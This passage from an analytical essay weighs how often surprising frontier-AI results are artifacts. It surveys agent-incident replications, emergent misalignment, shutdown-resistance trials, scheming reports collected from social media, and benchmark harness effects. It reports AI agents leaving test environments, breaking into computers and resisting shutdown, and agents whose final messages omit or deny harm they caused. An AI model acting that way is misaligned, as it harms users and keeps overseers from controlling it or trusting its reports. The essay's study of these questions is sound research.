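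Some of the 32 supported replications are less certain than others. Five have no control that differs from the incident condition only in the blamed feature. In two more, a rigged mail server copies every message, so sending any email counts as harm. At least 25 have neither problem.

### What a failed replication means

A replication that produced no harm in 15 sessions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 sessions, a 15-session replication has a 98.5% chance of missing it, yet an agent with a million users would make it constantly. Wang and colleagues therefore say that a failed replication doesn't show a report to be false.

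They investigated the 51 failures. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of them with the replication unchanged, which suggests that those reports describe mistakes current models no longer make. Another 16 replications reproduced the harm after changes such as giving the agent more time or restoring a product detail that had been left out. The last 12 never reproduced it. For seven of these, the reports included little about what led up to the harmful command, so the builders had to guess.

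Adding the later successes gives the headline figure of 89% (96 of 108). With the five current models, 51% were supported or suggestive, including 30% that were supported. The 89% is evidence that some model can make the mistake in some faithful version of the situation, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a current model will.

Three of the 12 complete failures involved models leaving their test environments, and nothing in the rebuilt tasks gave the model a reason to take the harmful step. These cases are the most similar to Anthropic's break-ins, which also took hours of work to develop, so short offline replications are probably least informative for the most alarming cases. Wang and colleagues did reproduce the first step of the Hugging Face incident. They listed a shared message board in the settings of 70 agents and gave half of them a task they could not finish. Eleven of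 those 35 agents asked for help on the board. When the settings listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents posted anything.

The controls test whether a feature of the situation caused the harm, but not the model's motive. To learn more about motive, Wang and colleagues returned to the first harmful step in 208 sessions and changed one thing at a time. Removing the task's request for that step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm in 63 sessions. In 53, a warning about the hazard had the same effect whether it came early or late, so the agent had apparently not noticed the danger. In 42 sessions, the agent took the step in at least four of five repeats, and no change stopped it, including a warning immediately beforehand. Carelessness or a literal reading of the task explains many of these incidents, and something closer to recklessness explains others.

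The agents' own accounts were weak evidence of what they had done or why. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, whose references to a simulation had at first seemed to explain its actions.

The choice of model explained only 2% of the variation in harm across the replications, while differences between the replications explained 75%. This seems to conflict with the gap between Mythos 5 and other models in Anthropic's replays, but the five models in ROGUE-AI mostly faced everyday hazards, such as a shared database, that any of them could easily overlook. Models may differ much more when the danger is obvious and they only have to decide whether to continue.

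### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Some surprising behaviour appears only after researchers change a model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of such questions, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this broad change in behaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

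To test whether any extra training on code could make a model misbehave, Betley and colleagues trained one copy on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with requests that said it was for a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the second copy was trained on the same insecure code, the apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter.

The controls make the effect hard to dismiss, but they don't show how general it is. It was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open models, and weaker in others given the same training. A replication in a new model therefore tests whether that model is susceptible, and a failure would be only weak evidence against the original finding. The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, so it doesn't estimate the share of all answers that would be harmful.

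### Anecdotes and controls

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs imitated what the trainers had just signed.

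Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often without a control condition, and describe the behaviour in words that assume a humanlike motive. The shutdown experiments show why controls matter. Palisade's trials established that models resisted shutdown, but a version in which the shutdown came after the task was needed to show how much the resistance depended on the unfinished maths problems.

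Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that one real failure can be enough for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. An engineer who finds one input that makes an aircraft's autopilot dive has learned something important without estimating how often pilots will enter it. The same is true of a widely used model, where a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would happen ten times a day if there were a million daily sessions.

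The two positions are compatible if claims don't go beyond the evidence. One genuine case proves that a failure is possible, and a developer should usually fix it without waiting for a controlled study. But one case can't establish how often the failure happens, and it is especially weak evidence about motive. Hubinger's argument also requires the failure to be real, which someone still has to check. Summerfield and colleagues worry about alarming conclusions drawn from weak evidence. Anthropic's July statement made the opposite mistake by drawing a reassuring conclusion about newer models from one model that happened to stop.

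## Whether frontier-model surprises deserve a higher or lower artifact prior

The invented speech study ended with an artifact prior of 36%. Whether a surprise from a frontier model deserves more suspicion than that depends on how quickly genuine surprises are arriving, as well as on how often people make mistakes. If A artifacts and G genuine results surprise specialists each month, then:

artifact prior = A / (A + G)

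Suppose 6 artifacts and 4 genuine results surprised specialists each month last year, and this year the figures are 12 and 20. Artifacts have doubled, but their share of surprises has fallen from 60% to 38% because genuine surprises have increased fivefold. Someone who follows only the debunkings would see them double and might conclude that AI results had become less trustworthy.

Both rates also depend on what specialists expect. Once they get used to better models, many genuine results no longer surprise them, but a leak that produces a near-perfect score may still surprise them. If genuine surprises then fell from 20 to 5 a month and artifacts from 12 to 9, the artifact share would rise to 64%, even though the models were as good as before. Rapid progress therefore lowers the artifact prior only while specialists' expectations lag behind that progress.

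Nobody has measured these two rates for frontier models. Arguments for a higher or lower prior are about which rate is growing faster.

### Reasons for a higher prior

Outsiders usually can't search a frontier model's training data for test questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new criteria and newly added companies, but Stanford HAI describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training data. Developers can filter out test questions themselves, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* points out that filters that match strings of words miss paraphrases. Testing finished models for contamination is no substitute for checking the data, since different methods rarely agreed in a comparison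 cited by *Beyond Accuracy* (2026).

Secret training data matters much less if the answer didn't exist when training ended. None of the 68 conjectures in the Erdős benchmark had been solved when Adamczewski and Bloom assembled it in August 2026, and the latest training cutoff they list for the models they tested is June. Those models can't have memorised the solutions. Later models might, so the organisers plan to leave out any problem solved before a model's cutoff.

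Complicated harnesses are a second reason for suspicion. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the higher score required a special harness that rival developers could not use.

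Whether such a gap makes a result an artifact depends on the claim. The 99.9% is accurate if OpenAI claims only that its model and harness together solve the puzzles, but it would be misleading next to a rival's score from the standard harness. Scores also depend on how well testers connect a harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

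Some differences between harnesses are also due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved between 40% and 67% of 15 simulated customer-service tasks, depending on the harness. That is a gap of only four tasks, and the noise in a single run was about half as large. *What Does a Harness Buy?* compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one and found real effects only for some combinations of model and harness, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another.

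Harnesses therefore matter most for claims that one model is better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. Reliability was 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing published research, but 0.15 on one about using websites, where a ranking from one harness says little about the ranking from another. (The lower estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.)

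Companies also have a commercial incentive to report results in the biased way that Tao described. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that readers of OpenAI's October release could not even tell what procedure had produced the proofs. The incentive is reversed for misbehaviour, because a company would rather blame the test than its product. These incentives are therefore a reason to doubt a company's claims about what its model can do, but not its admission that the model broke into somebody's computer.

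### Picking the oddest of 100 million conversations

Popular models have so many users that even rare accidents happen regularly, and people share the strangest ones. Suppose a model that really tends to plot against its users appears to do so in one conversation in 1,000. With a model that has no such tendency, jokes, role-play and misunderstandings still produce a similar transcript once in 10 million conversations. The table shows the probability of finding at least one such transcript.

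| Conversations searched | If the model has the tendency | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 10% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 99.995% |

Finding a strange transcript among 1,000 randomly chosen conversations is about 6,300 times as likely if the model has a real tendency to produce them as if they are accidents. The strangest transcript from 100 million conversations is almost no evidence of a tendency, because accidents alone would produce about ten like it. A real tendency would produce about 100,000, so counting them all would settle the question, but people post only some of them on social media.

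In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to make such posts more useful by collecting them systematically. They searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Possible reports of scheming or related behaviour | 183,420 |
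| Reports that a language model scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Fewer than one report in 200 passed the last filter, so even a very accurate filter could have let in many false cases. If it wrongly passed one report in 500, 367 of the 895 that passed would be errors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the model's scores on 52 posts agreed with human scores about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other, but 52 posts are far too few to measure an error rate of one in 500. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility.

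The trend is harder to attribute to false alarms. Reports grew 1.7-fold between the first and last months, while incidents grew from 65 to 319. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month had been false alarms, the same rate per report would have produced only about 111 in the last month. Something else would have to explain the other 208, such as wider use of AI agents, worse behaviour by newer models, or a change in what people post.

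METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving some deception. Like a list of debunkings, it gives a count of cases but not the total needed to calculate a rate.

Selection matters much less for results that people can check one by one. A correct proof from OpenAI's October release is still correct no matter how many other problems the agents failed to solve.

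### Claims about motive

A claim that a model deceived someone, or wanted to survive, is hard to test because several motives can produce the same actions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs, evidence that it has harmful effects, and evidence of why it occurs. They find that readers often mistake evidence that a behaviour occurs for evidence of why it occurs.

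The measured rate of a behaviour can depend on arbitrary grading choices. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from models with emergent misalignment, changing which model did the grading and whether borderline scores counted. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Any unusual training might therefore produce a few such answers, though far fewer than the 20% that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

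In a large study, the AI Security Institute tested models' motives by changing the situation, as DeepMind's team did for shutdown resistance. Clearer instructions and a conflict between the model's goals and its operators' had effects of similar size, so neither ambiguity nor misalignment is enough by itself to explain the unwanted actions.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation. The reviewers asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole trait, and whether its findings would apply outside the experiment. They judged that none gave more than weak evidence that a trait was present. They chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive findings, so a random sample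 might have given even weaker support.

This does not mean that all 19 studies were wrong. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and its verdicts concern the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a model has the trait. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic experiments on the most dangerous traits may be too risky to run, in which case the evidence would stay weak even if the traits were real. The difficulty of testing motives is therefore a better reason to call a claim unproven than false.

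People who dismiss such claims can be wrong too. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". A month later, Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

### Reasons for a lower prior

Rapid progress is the strongest reason for a lower prior, because it increases the number of genuine surprises. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published on 1 September 2026, called AI breakthroughs on problems of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. But progress can also increase the number of artifacts, since it lets more people produce impressive-looking results that they can't check themselves. The prior falls only where genuine results are increasing faster than artifacts, as they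 seem to be in mathematics.

Many published doubts about language models have also become outdated as the models improved. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

| Outcome by September 2026 | Findings out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Expired: a fifth of the original effect or less remains | 22 |
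| Weakened | 17 |
| Persists | 8 |
| Stronger than before | 3 |

Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer show, such as miscounting letters. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent any. Someone who still expects those failures will find ordinary competence surprising and may wrongly suspect an artifact.

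A finding can be true of the models of its time and false of later ones, so the 44% of findings that expired is not an artifact rate. The findings that lasted mostly concern preferences and judgement. One of the three that grew stronger is that models favour their own work when acting as judges, which is a reason to distrust results that depend on a language model's grades.

Prominent claims also attract more critics. The Decoder reported that Thomas Bloom corrected the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems right away. But this scrutiny comes after an announcement, so it mainly lowers the probability that a surviving claim is an artifact. Suppose 40 of 100 announcements are artifacts and critics expose 28 of them within a month. Then 12 of the 72 surviving claims are artifacts, or 17%. If the company keeps its evidence private and critics expose only eight, the share among the survivors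 is 35%, slightly below the initial 40%.

A result can be hard to check even when the evidence is public. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians considered the Navier-Stokes proof correct but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to understand. The computer check matters more for such a paper than for a short proof, because having many readers is less of a safeguard.

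### When outsiders can rerun the model

Anyone with access to a released model can try to reproduce its reported behavior. For instance, when some people thought GPT-4 was getting worse in 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that it had lost any abilities. It had begun to respond differently to some prompts and needed slightly different wording to show the same abilities. Reruns can also be cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that running all their rebuilt incidents on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

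This safeguard doesn't exist for unreleased models. The unit distance result came from an internal model unavailable to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). OpenAI's October proofs also came from an unreleased model. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, so outsiders may never be able to repeat what that model did in testing.

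Researchers can sometimes try to reproduce a result with a different model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the unit distance result. The essay argues that the discovery did not show that the internal model was more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI might have tried many problems until one worked. This is a reasonable objection to claims about the new model, but the comparison is imperfect because someone who knows that a problem has been solved also knows that it is worth trying.

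Withdrawn models cause the same difficulty later on. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes studies of models such as GPT-3, which newer ones had replaced by the time the results appeared. Once a company retires a model, critics can study only the records that remain. If a rerun on its successor fails, nobody can tell whether the original result was an artifact or the two models behave differently.

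Finally, computers can check some results. Epoch AI expects bugs in the proof assistant Lean to let a wrong proof through only very rarely. But formal proofs can be enormous. The unit distance disproof was 18 pages, and its Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Newer models can write formal proofs much faster. Lean can't check a claim that a model deceived its user, though, because that claim has no formal statement.

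### What carries over from academic classifiers

An academic classifier result usually comes from one small dataset split into training and test parts. Most of the flaws in Kapoor and Narayanan's list leak information between the two parts. A frontier model learns from much of the internet, and testers then give it open-ended tasks, often with tools and a computer to use. We can't use the share of medical papers that select features on test data to estimate how often a test environment has an open internet connection. Errors in filling in missing values, scaling columns or duplicating rare cases mostly don't arise in these open-ended tests.

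Other academic artifacts have close counterparts.

| In an academic study | With a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Copies of test cases in the training data | Test questions or paraphrases in the training data |
| An input that reveals the answer | A project history that contains the finished repair |
| Choosing a model by its test score | Choosing a harness or the best attempt by its test score |
| A weak baseline | No attempt to get the same result from an older model |

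Some frontier-model cases are almost identical to the academic ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that the worked examples included with an official agent for the customer-service benchmark overlapped the benchmark's test set. Shortcuts carry over as well. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a dataset in which a model had to decide how one sentence related to another. A program that saw only the second sentence was right 67% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

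Similar flaws can still have different effects. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark. After Epoch corrected them, the models' scores rose and their ranking stayed much the same. The errors had hidden some of the models' ability, whereas academic auditors would find a 42% flaw rate alarming.

No comparable audit of frontier results exists to replace the academic rate. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* examined over 2,000 papers on language models from 2020 to 2024 and found an increase in claims about reasoning made without any human evaluation. It measured research practices, and nobody has checked how many of the surprising results were artifacts.

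### A separate prior for each type of claim

The arguments on both sides apply to some claims much more than others, so a single prior for all frontier-model surprises would be misleading. The ranges below are judgements informed by the evidence but not calculated from it. They apply before anyone has investigated the claim. The shifts are relative to the 36% in the speech example.

| Type of claim | Likeliest artifact | Best available denominator | Shift | Range (judgement) |
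|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof of a well-known problem | The formal statement differs from the question | 7 Erdős problems with accepted formal proofs, 4 clearly solved | Down | 1–10% |
| Benchmark score | Contamination or an unfair choice of harness | None for surprising scores; audits count only faulty tasks | Little change | 25–55% |
| Claimed discovery without a machine-checked proof | Somebody had already found it | 13 correct answers to the intended Erdős question, 8 already known | Up | 25–65% |
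| Observed behaviour | A wrong or exaggerated account | 253 incident records, at most 9 of which failed a source check | Down | 5–20% |
| Attributed motive | Ambiguous instructions, carelessness or a drive to finish the task | 19 studies, none with more than weak evidence that a trait was present | Up | 50–85% |

For proofs, the range assumes that an expert has reviewed the formal statement. Three of the seven Erdős problems in that row (43%) were not clearly solved, but problems that many specialists have studied are much less likely to contain such ambiguities. An obscure problem with an unreviewed statement would need a range closer to 20–50%.

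The range for benchmark scores applies to claims that a model is much more capable than people thought. Changing the harness can account for a ten-point lead, but faulty tasks often make scores too low, so the two effects partly cancel out. For discoveries, the prior should be near the upper end of the range if the result was announced without a proper literature search, and near the lower end if outside specialists examined it first.

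The range for observed behaviour starts close to the 4% of records that failed the check and allows for posts nobody has compared with a better source. It covers only whether the model did what the report describes, because real behaviour may be too rare to reproduce.

A motive attributed to a model counts as an artifact here if further tests would favour a more ordinary explanation. Wang and colleagues found that 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. In each of these, an agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its assigned task. These incidents suggest that carelessness should be the first explanation to test, though few of the reports had claimed a sinister motive.

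If surprises were split evenly among the five types, the midpoints of these ranges would give an overall artifact prior of 34%, close to the academic figure by coincidence. If 60% were machine-checked proofs and 10% each of the other types, the prior would be 20%. If 60% were attributed motives instead, it would be 51%. A change in what people announce could therefore move the overall prior by about 30 points, even if no type of claim became more or less reliable.
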